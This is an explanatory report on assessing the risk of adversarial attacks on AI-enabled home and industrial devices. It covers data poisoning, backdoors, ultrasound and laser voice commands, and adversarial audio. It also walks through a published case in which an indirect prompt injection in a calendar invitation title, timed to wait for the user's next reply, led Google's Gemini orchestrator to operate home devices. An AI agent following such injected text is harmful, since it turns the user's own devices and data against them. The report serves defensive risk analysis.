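# Assessing the risk of adversarial attacks on AI-enabled devices in smart homes and industrial systems

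## Connected devices that act on a model's output, and what a risk assessment asks

Many household and industrial devices now act on the output of a machine-learning model, a program that learned its behaviour from examples rather than following rules an engineer wrote. A voice assistant turns speech into a command and unlocks a door. In a waterworks, a model raises an alarm when pressures and flows depart from their usual pattern. An adversarial attack manipulates such a model's inputs, training data or parameters to make it behave as the attacker wants. Much of the early research on these attacks concerned spam filters and image classifiers, where a successful attack produces a wrong label. When the output controls a lock, valve or motor, the same kind of error can let in a burglar, leave a failing pump running or injure a worker.

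The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked physical devices, and the industrial IoT consists of the sensors, controllers and machines in factories and utilities. Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can fool the models in such systems, but a risk assessor has to determine whether anyone is likely to be harmed as a result.

### The loop from sensor to actuator

A sensor measures something, and a model turns the measurement into an output, such as a transcript, a name or an anomaly score. Software then applies a rule to that output and issues a command. An actuator, meaning any component that acts on the physical world, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the changed environment, and the loop repeats.

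Some door locks can be opened through a voice assistant. The microphone in a smart speaker records a sentence, a speech-recognition model transcribes it, and another program (now often a large language model) matches the words to an action and sends an "unlock" command to the motor in the door. In a common setup, the speaker runs only a small model that detects its wake word, the larger models run in the manufacturer's cloud, and a hub in the house relays the command to the lock.

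In a pumping station, by contrast, sensors report pressure and flow to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs the pumps by conventional rules. An anomaly detector, a model that has learned the station's normal behaviour, raises an alarm when the readings depart from it. The model has no control over the valves, so an operator decides whether to shut one. An attack on the model does damage by suppressing alarms, so that nobody acts on a fault, or by causing so many false alarms that the operators shut down the plant or begin to ignore them.

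An industrial plant can run AI models in several places. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, groups these places using the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into layers, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Some modern controllers at level 1 run lightweight, pre-trained models to detect anomalies locally. At levels 2 and 3, predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and forecast maintenance. Large language models are mostly used in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

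Where a model runs affects its security. A model on a small device usually has to run at reduced numerical precision, which can add weaknesses to those of the original model. Moving the computation to a gateway or the cloud reduces the load on the device, but Xu and Li (2026) point out in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* that it can add delay and expose more private data in transit. It also gives an intruder another connection to tamper with.

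One loop can also trigger another. Griffioen and Sinopoli (2021), in *Assessing Risks and Modeling Threats in the Internet of Things*, describe an attacker who takes over a smart plug and switches off the air conditioning. When the room temperature passes a threshold, a connected service opens the windows, leaving the house open to a burglar. An assessor who examines devices one at a time could miss this risk, because no single device malfunctions badly enough to cause concern.

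### Where an attack enters

The standard vocabulary for attacks on models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition of its taxonomy AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks mainly by whether they occur during a model's training or after its deployment.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts part of the training data so that the finished model behaves wrongly. A plant that trained its detector years ago can still be exposed, because many operators retrain their detectors on recent readings as pumps wear and processes drift. In the attack Vassilev and colleagues describe, corrupted sensors send signals that resemble the planned attack during the retraining period. The detector learns to treat these signals as normal, and the real attack later passes without an alarm.

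A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually plant it by poisoning the training data, but someone who controls the training software or the model's parameters can also plant it. Ordinary acceptance tests tend to miss a backdoor because the model works normally without the trigger. The attacker typically has to reach the system twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to present the trigger, which may be an ordinary object such as a pair of sunglasses in front of a camera.

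In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's input while the model is in use, causing a wrong output without changing the model itself. For example, the attacker might hold a printed pattern up to a camera or play a slightly altered recording to a microphone.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads on its user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker doesn't need to touch the device or speak to it, and the victim is often the model's user.

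In false data injection, the attacker replaces real sensor readings with false ones while the system is running. The term is used in control-system security and does not appear in NIST's index of attacks on models. But an injection is also an evasion attack if the attacker chooses the false readings so that a detector will accept them, and a poisoning attack if the readings later end up in training data. False readings can also do harm where there is no model, by misleading a conventional controller or the person watching the screen.

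Evasion attacks can also be classed as digital or physical. A digital attack alters the data the model receives, for example by editing an image file or a stream of readings. A physical attack alters the scene, sound or object that the sensor picks up, so the change has to work despite distance, lighting, echoes and the sensor's flaws. Digital experiments are far easier to run, but an attack that works in one may fail in front of a real camera.

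### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Researchers use white-box attacks chiefly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker, so the success rate in such a test is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how often real attacks would succeed.

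Keeping a model's details secret offers limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That many queries to a victim's device might be noticed, but an attacker can buy the same device and practise on it privately. An attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target, since different models often make the same mistakes.

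Labels such as "white-box" leave out much of what an assessor needs to know. Xu and Li argue that a study should also state which interfaces the attacker can query, what the attacker can physically or digitally alter, and what counts as success. An attacker who knows the classifier perfectly but doesn't know that a detector guards it is weaker than "white-box" suggests.

### How small is a small change?

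Researchers usually state evasion as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, f(x) the model's output for it, and δ (delta) the change that the attacker adds. The attacker then looks for the δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The attacker wants the smallest change within this bound that alters the output. If no such change exists, the attack fails at that ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong output t, such as "this is the owner", replaces the first condition with f(x + δ) = t.

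Several norms are in use. One counts how many numbers in the input have changed, another measures the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, and a third takes only the largest single change. Under this last norm, a bound of 8 on an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 255 means that no value may change by more than 8. People generally don't notice such a change, so the bound is used as a stand-in for the requirement that a human would see the same picture.

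For sound, the formula is a weaker guide to what people perceive. Listeners can miss a fairly strong disturbance when a louder sound at a nearby pitch covers it, yet hear a faint tone in a quiet room. One change can therefore be audible and another inaudible even though the formula gives them the same size. A change that the attacker plays through the air must also still work after the room and the microphone have altered it, and the formula includes neither effect.

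The idea of an imperceptible change hardly applies to a pressure reading, because nobody perceives the pressure directly. Suppose operators must open a relief valve at 6.0 bar. Altering a reading from 6.1 to 5.9 changes it by about 3 per cent and hides the danger. Altering it from 6.1 to 3.0 might be just as easy for an intruder on the network, but the figure would no longer fit the pump speed and the flow next to it. The attacker must therefore keep the false reading consistent with the other sensors, recent readings and the physics of the plant. A useful formula would need a further condition, that x + δ be a set of readings the plant could actually produce. Units are also a problem, because a norm that adds up changes in bar, degrees and litres per second depends on how the analyst has scaled them.

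Xu and Li conclude that a change has limited security significance if it exists only in the model's rescaled input and no real signal could reproduce it. An assessor who reads that an attack succeeded "at ε = 0.1" learns very little until someone works out what an attacker would have to do to produce a change of that size.

### A stolen password also opens the door

An intruder who has the owner's password needs none of the attacks above. They can open the lock from the manufacturer's app without the speech model making a mistake. This is ordinary device compromise, which has a long record. Mirai, malware that took over cameras and routers and used them to knock much of the internet offline, got in largely because owners had never changed the default passwords.

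The distinction between the two kinds of attack is reasonably clear. An attack on the model exploits the statistical way it learned from data, while ordinary compromise exploits passwords, software flaws, network connections or unguarded hardware. Vassilev and colleagues confine their taxonomy to attacks on models and leave the rest to traditional cybersecurity. That is sensible for a taxonomy, but a risk assessor has to consider both.

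One reason is that attackers can choose how to attack. The 2012 revision of NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* uses the term "threat shifting" for the way adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their target, timing or method. They tend to take the path of least resistance. If a household hardens its face recognition but keeps a weak password, a burglar's chances barely change. Conversely, as passwords and software improve, the model may become the easier way in.

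Attackers can also combine the two kinds of attack. To falsify readings inside a plant, an intruder normally has to break into the network first, which is an ordinary compromise. Griffioen and Sinopoli analyse incidents as sequences of this sort, in which each step provides the information or access needed for the next. The two kinds of attack also need separate remedies, such as changing a leaked password and retraining a model that misreads a printed pattern. CISA therefore tells plant operators that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems, and lists AI-specific attacks in addition to the older risks.

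### Risk, likelihood and impact

NIST defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens someone or something, typically a function of likelihood and impact. Likelihood combines the chance that somebody starts an attack with the chance that the attack then causes harm. It needs a time frame, such as ten per cent per year. For a deliberate attack, the estimate depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, which are harder to observe than the failure rate of a pump.

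Impact is how bad the event would be. For a connected device, it includes injury and damage as well as lost data or money. NIST allows an assessor to report different kinds of harm separately instead of combining them in a single figure, which seems wise when one of them is physical injury. Residual risk is the risk that remains once defences are in place, and the owner must decide whether to accept it.

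Many assessors use scores or words like "low" and "high" instead of probabilities. Griffioen and Sinopoli object, with some justification, that one consultant's "low" may be another's "medium". Explicit probabilities show where assessors are guessing, although they do not make up for the shortage of evidence.

### From attempt to harm

An attack usually causes harm only if five things happen in sequence: someone attempts the attack, the attacker gains the necessary access, the attack misleads the model, the model's error leads to a harmful action, and no safeguard stops that action in time. The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each estimated assuming that all the earlier steps have occurred.

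Consider a face-recognition lock on one house over one year. All the numbers below are invented.

| Link | What has to happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Somebody tries to fool the lock | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Access | The intruder reaches the camera with a suitable pattern | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Model misled | The model takes the intruder for the owner | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Harmful action | The software responds by ordering the door to unlock | 0.3 | 0.0135 |
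| No safeguard | Nothing independent of the model, such as a required PIN, blocks the order | 0.1 | 0.00135 |

The result is 0.00135, or about one chance in 740 per year. A laboratory paper on the same attack would report a 90 per cent success rate. Both figures can be correct, because the laboratory figure covers only the third link, but a reader who took it for the yearly risk to a household would overestimate that risk by a factor of more than 600.

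A better attack therefore need not mean a much greater risk. If researchers improve the attack until it never fails, the third link goes from 0.9 to 1 and the yearly probability rises only to 0.0015. If someone finds a way to carry out the attack from another country, the links for attempt and access could both rise sharply, even with the same laboratory success rate. The last row shows residual risk, since the safeguard reduces the yearly probability from 0.0135 to 0.00135.

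Multiplying the five numbers is valid only if each is conditional on the links before it, and an assessor who takes them from unrelated sources will often get this wrong. For example, an intruder who has already broken into a plant's network may also be able to switch off the alarm. If that raises the chance that the safeguard fails from 0.1 to 0.8, the product becomes eight times larger, 0.0108. The laboratory's 0.9 may also be wrong for the third row if it comes from a white-box digital test and the intruder has to use a printed sheet in bad light.

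A small probability per house can also add up to a large total. Across a million houses with the same lock, the invented figure of one in 740 a year would mean about 1,350 harmful intrusions a year on average. Because the locks all use the same model, one working pattern might open many of them in the same week. The figure also doesn't measure severity. Insurance can cover a one-in-740 chance of losing a television, but the same chance of a chemical release would be intolerable in almost any plant.

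## Voice assistants commanded by ultrasound and laser light

Researchers showed with ultrasound in 2017 and with laser light in 2019 that a voice assistant's microphone can register commands that a person in the room cannot hear. Designers had long assumed that it could not. The speech-recognition model worked properly in both demonstrations, transcribing a clear command and passing it on although nobody had spoken.

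### Speech carried on ultrasound

People hear sound up to about 20 kHz, and phones and smart speakers filter out anything higher before they digitise the signal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got round the filter by exploiting a flaw in the parts that come before it. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage strictly proportional to the incoming sound s. A real one adds a little of the sound squared:

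output = A·s + B·s²

Here A and B are constants of the hardware. The attacker uses a recorded command, m(t), to vary the loudness of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f, so that s = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft). All of this sound lies above the range of human hearing. But the square of a cosine consists of a constant and a wave at twice the frequency, so the squared term also puts

(B/2)·(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

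into the audible range. The filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves this expression, in which 2m(t) is the spoken command. The 1 carries no sound, and m(t)² is a distortion that the recognisers tolerated.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 kinds of device, including iPhones, Android phones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi, and succeeded on nearly all of them. They counted a success only when the transcript matched the command word for word. The maximum distance ranged from 2 to 175 cm, and was 165 cm for the Echo. Much of that variation came from the hardware. With Siri, an iPhone 4s accepted commands at up to 175 cm, but an iPhone 6s only at up to 4 cm. An iPhone 6 Plus accepted no commands, although its wake word still worked at 2 cm. Background noise also affected the results, as an Apple Watch carried out a command to enter airplane mode every time in office noise but only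 30 per cent of the time in street noise.

Most of these tests used a laboratory signal generator and a specialised loudspeaker. The team also built a portable version, which worked at up to 27 cm, from a Samsung phone and less than $3 worth of extra parts. Song and Mittal (2017) reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that their attack succeeded every time against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80 per cent of the time against an Echo at 2 metres.

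For a household, the most worrying result was that the Echo correctly transcribed an order to open the back door. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report that a lock opened, and they did not test garage doors or purchases. The actions they completed included placing a video call from a phone and changing the Audi's navigation.

### Speech carried on laser light

An attacker can't extend the range of ultrasound simply by turning up the power, because the loudspeaker then distorts the signal and makes the command audible. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the longest known range as 7.62 metres, achieved with an array of 61 loudspeakers. The researchers instead varied the brightness of a laser beam to match the waveform of a recorded command and aimed the beam at the small hole above a microphone. The microphone's output followed the brightness as if it were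 sound pressure.

To find out why, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip that reads the signal produced an electric current, which disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque epoxy. Light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally vibrates with sound, still produced a signal, so they concluded that the beam was probably making the membrane move. *SoK*, a review of attacks on sensors (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), describes this second route as a chain in which light becomes heat, then movement, then voltage.

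All 17 devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested responded to laser commands at close range. The power required ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9. The US limit for a consumer laser pointer is 5 milliwatts. At that power, the Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus accepted all four test commands three times in a row at the end of a 110-metre corridor. No phone responded beyond 10 metres, even at 60 milliwatts. In a more realistic trial, the team stood in a bell tower at night and commanded a Google Home 75 metres away, behind a closed double-glazed window.

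*Light Commands*, the project web page by Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, lists a laser pointer at about $14, the electronics that drive it at $339, an amplifier at $28 and a telephoto lens at $200, or about $580 in total without the laptop and tripod. Cost is therefore a weak barrier, but the attacker also needs a steady aim and a clear view of the device, so a speaker on a window sill is more exposed than one behind a bookcase.

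### Locks, garage doors and purchases

An attacker needs more than an accepted command to open a door. Sugawara and colleagues scored their garage-door and purchase commands by whether the device recognised the words, and the tests involved no actual garage door or delivery. They then examined separately what real products required before acting.

The August Smart Lock Pro asked for a spoken PIN but set no limit on wrong guesses. The researchers wrote a program that tried every number in a synthetic voice. Each attempt took about 13 seconds, so all 10,000 four-digit codes would take 36 hours, and the lock opened when the program reached the right one. The speaker asked for the code again after every failure, although an attacker could first order it to lower its volume. Alexa's own PIN check allowed three wrong attempts before it required the owner's phone. Against a randomly chosen four-digit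 PIN, three guesses succeed 0.03 per cent of the time. The same laser attack on the same microphone could thus be nearly certain to open one door and nearly certain to fail at another, because of a setting that has nothing to do with speech recognition. (An attacker who overhears the owner saying the PIN doesn't have to guess.)

Assistant-enabled garage doors often required no PIN, so an intruder could bypass a well-protected front door. With speaker recognition switched on, Google and Amazon speakers refused purchases requested in unfamiliar voices but still unlocked doors for them. The companies had designed the feature to personalise content and tell users apart, and the researchers suggest that purchases failed because the device couldn't determine whom to bill.

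Speaker recognition was off by default on smart speakers at the time. It was on by default on phones, but Apple and Google checked only the wake word, so an attacker could say the rest of the command in any voice. The researchers also tried the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service. On each of the four phones and tablets they tested, one of those voices passed as the owner's.

### Audio that people and recognisers interpret differently

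Adversarial audio is an evasion attack that exploits the speech recognition model rather than the microphone, which records the sound accurately. The attacker adds a disturbance to a song or a sentence so that people hear the original, perhaps with some noise, while the model transcribes something else.

Such audio often stops working when a loudspeaker plays it in a real room. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) presented an attack that was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to succeed over the air against a complex recogniser based on recurrent networks. Attackers usually address the problem by simulating the room's echoes. If r is the pattern of echoes that a room produces from a short click, the recogniser receives the altered sound x + δ convolved with r, so every moment of the sound arrives with those echoes. The attacker therefore looks for one δ that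 produces the wanted transcript across many simulated rooms, as in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019).

Chen and Sakuma reported successful attacks at up to 6 metres without a direct line between loudspeaker and listener, according to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023). The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Devil's Whisper, a black-box attack that combines a substitute model, built from queries to the target, with a stronger recogniser that the attacker knows fully.

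Recent results depend heavily on how researchers define success. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), phones re-recorded altered speech from a loudspeaker, and the recogniser's word error rate was 78 per cent, against 7 per cent for unaltered speech played the same way. That is a severe failure, but garbling a sentence is much easier than turning it into a chosen one. Garbling could stop an owner from locking a door by voice, but it would not let a burglar unlock one. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) applied a stricter test, which required the recogniser to output an exact target sentence. One version of that attack, which took an hour to compute, failed in all ten playings, with a word error rate of 44 per cent, even though the researchers had full knowledge of the model.

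Distance also weakens the effect. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested AudioShield, a tool that alters speech so that recognisers can't transcribe it, by playing its output to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. The paper reports that the tool protected speech less well as the listening device moved further away. Of the three kinds of attack, adversarial audio has the weakest evidence that it can open a particular door in an ordinary room.

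### Deceiving the sensor or the model

Xiao and colleagues distinguish attacks on sensors from adversarial examples, which their review excludes because they don't exploit a fault in the sensor. Ultrasound and laser attacks both exploit a fault in the microphone's hardware. Microphones are meant to receive sound, but ultrasound is outside their intended frequency range, and they should not respond to light at all.

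An investigator could often tell a laser attack from a command hidden in a song by playing the microphone's recording to a person. The person would hear the command after a laser attack, but would hear the song after a hidden-command attack, even though the recogniser's log showed a command.

Some attacks belong to both categories. To wake a phone by ultrasound, the attacker must also imitate its owner's voice, so the model that checks the voice makes a mistake while the model that transcribes the words works correctly. Another attack, VRIFLE, uses ultrasound to add an adversarial disturbance to the user's speech.

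An assessment that examines only the model can miss substantial risk. Suppose an assessor runs thousands of altered recordings through a recogniser and it transcribes every one correctly. The third step in the five-step chain from attempt to harm, the probability that the attack misleads the model, would be close to zero, and so would the product of the five steps. A laser could still open the door, because that attack works even when the recogniser makes no mistake. The third step therefore has to cover any false input that the system accepts, whichever component lets it in.

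Retraining the recogniser on adversarial audio would not fix the flaw in the microphone, and a recogniser that copes better with distorted speech might make attacks easier. An assessor also cannot assume that a result for one product applies to another just because both run the same assistant, as the two iPhones running Siri show. Software does have some influence, since on one Facebook Portal, with the laser aimed at the same microphone, attacking Facebook's assistant took six times as much power as attacking Alexa.

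### Newer devices

Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and August before they published. They suggested that manufacturers put opaque barriers over microphones, have the assistant ask a random question before acting, and compare the signals from a device's microphones, since a narrow beam strikes only one of them. The last defence is limited because a modified laser flashlight lit a whole Google Home from 10 metres and still delivered commands. Fabric alone did not protect the cloth-covered Google Home Mini, which responded at 20 metres but not at 27.

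Tests published in 2025 show that ultrasound attacks still work on fairly recent hardware. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) put 12 small loudspeakers behind a 3D-printed structure that strengthens the ultrasound and absorbs audible leakage. The device fits in a travel bag. Across 12 targets, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time at an average distance of 8.85 metres. The iPhone 14 Pro was the easiest target, so the resistance Zhang and colleagues found in the iPhone 6 Plus was evidently not a lasting feature of Apple's phones. The team tested commands that sent messages and placed calls, but did not test any on locks.

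The device sends each command five times. These attempts probably aren't independent, because a badly aimed beam or a resistant microphone would make all five fail. If they were independent, a 76 per cent success rate per attempt would give a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent ultrasound through a tabletop from a transmitter hidden underneath. Using a voice forged from about five seconds of the owner's speech, they woke the assistant with a median success rate above 89.8 per cent on six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S24. If five seconds of speech can defeat speaker recognition, it is a weaker safeguard than it was in 2019. However, the attacker must first place a transmitter under the table, and success fell from 84 per cent through a 10 mm board to about 33 per cent through a 20 mm one. The study did not test smart speakers.

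There is less evidence on lasers. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, tested a 3D-printed microphone cover on nine devices and report that it stopped a laser attack, along with every ultrasonic and adversarial attack they tried within its known range. Because they were testing the cover, their results don't establish how far away a current, uncovered speaker would respond to a laser. They also explain that owners and outside security firms can do little about the microphones themselves because these usually sit inside closed, proprietary chips. None of these 2025 studies rechecked the PIN limits or the default speaker-recognition settings, so the 2019 and 2020 findings on both may be out of date.

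These tests also do not cover the versions of Alexa and Google's assistant rebuilt around large language models. Researchers have started to consider ultrasound attacks on such systems, and *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) includes ultrasound in a set of attacks on language-model agents that take audio input. A new model alone would probably not help, because it would receive the same clear command from the microphone. A language model also makes the assistant vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which does not require a laser or a line of sight to the device.

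## Calendar invitations that made Google's Gemini operate a home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) operated the devices in an apartment by sending a calendar invitation. They used indirect prompt injection against Gemini, Google's large language model, which can answer questions about its user's email and calendar and control connected devices. The attacker had to know the victim's email address but could be in another country, whereas an attacker with a laser needs a clear view of the microphone.

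The study also includes a full risk assessment with every score, so readers can check the arithmetic and compare the predicted effect of defences with what happened after Google introduced some.

### From the calendar to the home controls

Gemini's assistants consist of several agents, which are programs built around language models. One of them, the orchestrator, responds to the user, plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Each specialised agent has tools, such as functions for listing the week's events or switching on a light.

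Google allowed only the orchestrator to start another agent, and each agent's context (the text it was working from) was not shared with the others, so the calendar agent could not reach the home agent directly. But it had to return its results to the orchestrator. Those results included the titles of the user's events, and anyone who sends an invitation can write its title.

Nassi and colleagues put their instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched the title and included it in its output to the orchestrator. The attacker's text was then in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator treated it as an instruction. Google's safeguards prevented the text from starting an unrelated agent immediately, so the researchers instructed the orchestrator to wait for the user's next ordinary reply. The orchestrator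 then called the home agent as it would for a genuine request. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, published a follow-up, *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), which credits this delaying technique to the researcher Johann Rehberger.

The orchestrator had permission to call the home agent, and the home agent had permission to operate the devices, so an attacker didn't have to steal a password or break into the home's network. Limiting what the calendar agent could do gave little protection, because its output influenced the orchestrator, which had much wider powers.

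The attack works only if the invitation reaches the calendar. Google lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. They also point out that some plausible attackers, such as a spouse, a colleague or a former friend, would already be known senders.

### What happened in the apartment

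Using their own accounts, the researchers made Gemini's mobile app open the windows, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights. The attack worked against a product in public use, which is a stronger finding than success against a model in a laboratory. The researchers filmed the demonstrations but do not report how many attempts each one took, so the attack's reliability is unknown.

"Opening the windows" may also overstate what the attack did. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. That would fit Google's limits on Gemini, which could control window coverings, lights and heating but could not perform some actions on locks, doors, garage doors and cameras, according to a Google help text quoted by Willison (2024). A raised shutter lets someone look in, but a burglar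 would still have to get through the glass. The study does not report opening a lock.

A burglar would also have trouble with the timing. The shutters move when the resident asks Gemini about the calendar and then replies, so the attacker doesn't choose the moment. But the app works anywhere, so the resident might be at the office when it happens. Nassi and colleagues note that someone who was away might not discover a running boiler for hours or days.

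The researchers used the same method for attacks that did not affect the home. They deleted calendar events, sent the titles of meetings and emails to an outside server, estimated a user's location from the phone's internet address, and started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. The attacks that opened a browser or Zoom worked only on Android, because they relied on how Android lets one app launch another.

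### Likelihood as an average of six scores

To assess the risk, Nassi and colleagues adapted TARA (threat analysis and risk assessment), a procedure from the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. An assessor first identifies what the user could lose and who might attack, then scores each threat for likelihood and impact, and looks up the resulting risk in a matrix. Finally, the assessor repeats the scoring assuming defences are in place.

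Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. A high score means that the attack is easy.

| Factor | Scores 3 if the attack needs | Scores 0 if the attack needs | Window attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only organised threat actors own | 3 |
| Expertise | A layperson | A group of data scientists | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | No particular moment | A chance that comes about once a year | 3 |
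| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | Details of how the assistant works inside | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | Months | 3 |
| User interaction | Nothing from the victim | Extensive cooperation from the victim | 2 |

The window attack's average score is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5, which makes it "very likely" on a scale with five bands: "very unlikely" below 0.6, "unlikely" from 0.6, "moderately likely" from 1.2, "likely" from 1.8 and "very likely" from 2.4. Twelve of the other thirteen threats are also "very likely" because they use the same method. The remaining threat, phishing, is only "likely" because the victim has to type in passwords or card details, so user interaction scores 0 and the average drops to 2.17.

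The researchers call this part of the method "Likelihood/Practicality", but practicality is the better word because all six factors measure how easy the attack is. None measures whether anybody wants to open a particular person's windows, or whether Gemini can open them. The scores also have no time frame. Of the five links from attempt to harm, they give some information about access and misleading the model, but hardly any about the chance of an attempt. "Very likely" therefore cannot be converted into a probability per year.

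Averaging also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. An attack that scored 3 on five factors and 0 on user interaction would average 2.5 and count as "very likely", even if hardly any victim would cooperate as much as the attack required. Multiplying the probabilities of the five links avoids this problem.

The score for user interaction is also open to dispute. Nassi and colleagues give it a 2, for a frequent action, because they say the average user checks meetings or emails several times a day. But the victim has to ask Gemini about them to trigger the attack, and reading the entries in the calendar app is not enough. For someone who asks Gemini about once a month, 1 would be a fairer score, and the average would fall to 14 / 6 = 2.33, which is only "likely".

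### Impact as the worst of four categories

The researchers rate impact in four categories (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and use the worst rating as the overall score. They rate the financial impact of opening the windows "negligible" and the operational impact "minor", since the resident can close them again. Safety is "severe" because a burglar could climb in, and privacy is "critical" because someone could photograph the resident at home. The overall impact is therefore "critical" because of the privacy rating, although this threat has the clearest physical consequence.

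That privacy rating is questionable. The scale reserves "critical" for the theft of sensitive data or the live recording of the user, but an open window would lead to a recording only if someone were outside with a camera. If privacy were rated "severe" instead, the overall impact would be "severe" too.

The scale settled these three safety ratings in advance, because its definition of "severe" uses an opened window as its example, and its definition of "moderate" uses an activated boiler and switched-off lights. An assessor using a different scale could reasonably have asked what happens if the boiler runs for two days, or whether anyone in the home depends on the lights.

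The study describes risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, but in practice the assessor reads it from this matrix:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
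| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

The window attack is rated "very likely" with a "critical" impact, which makes its risk "critical". The full results follow, including the scores that Nassi and colleagues expected once defences were in place.

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
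| Streaming the user's video | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Worm that spreads by email | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Likely | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very likely | Very high | Medium |
| Toxic content | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
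| Activating the boiler | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
| Locating the user | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
| Spam | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Very likely | Low | Very low |

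The evidence for the 14 entries varies. The researchers did not repeat the disinformation attack, which Rehberger had already demonstrated. They present the worm as something an attacker could build from the theft of emails, and phishing as a variation on the spam attack.

### Where the 73 per cent comes from

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list rates four threats critical, two very high and four high, which is 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. The difference most likely arises because their table gives the Zoom attack two rows, one for delivery by invitation and one for email. Counting both rows gives 11 of 15, or 73 per cent. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* also reports 15 exploits in the team's presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

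Two impact scores are also inconsistent. For downloading a file, the researchers rate the safety impact "moderate" but the overall impact "minor". Under their rule that the worst category decides, the overall impact would be "moderate" and the risk "high", raising the share to 11 of 14, or 79 per cent. For disinformation, the text rates the safety impact "minor" but the table rates it "negligible". Using the text's rating would raise the risk from low to medium without changing the share.

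These errors are small, and most of the threats are rated high or worse under any of the counts. The percentage means little anyway, because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose to list and how finely they divided them. Adding a few harmless pranks to the list would have lowered it without making anyone safer.

### One point from a different answer

The researchers then scored the threats again on the assumption that Google had adopted five defences:

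- Context isolation prevents agents from sharing their contexts with one another.
- Chaining prevention stops an agent from launching another agent, and requires the user's approval when one request triggers a second tool.
- Input and output validation uses fixed rules to catch signs of an attack, such as text that tries to call an agent.
- Control-flow integrity blocks an action, or asks the user to confirm it, if it follows from outside content.
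- A/B testing runs the session with and without the outside content and looks for differences. If Gemini wants to open a window only when it has read the invitation, something is wrong.

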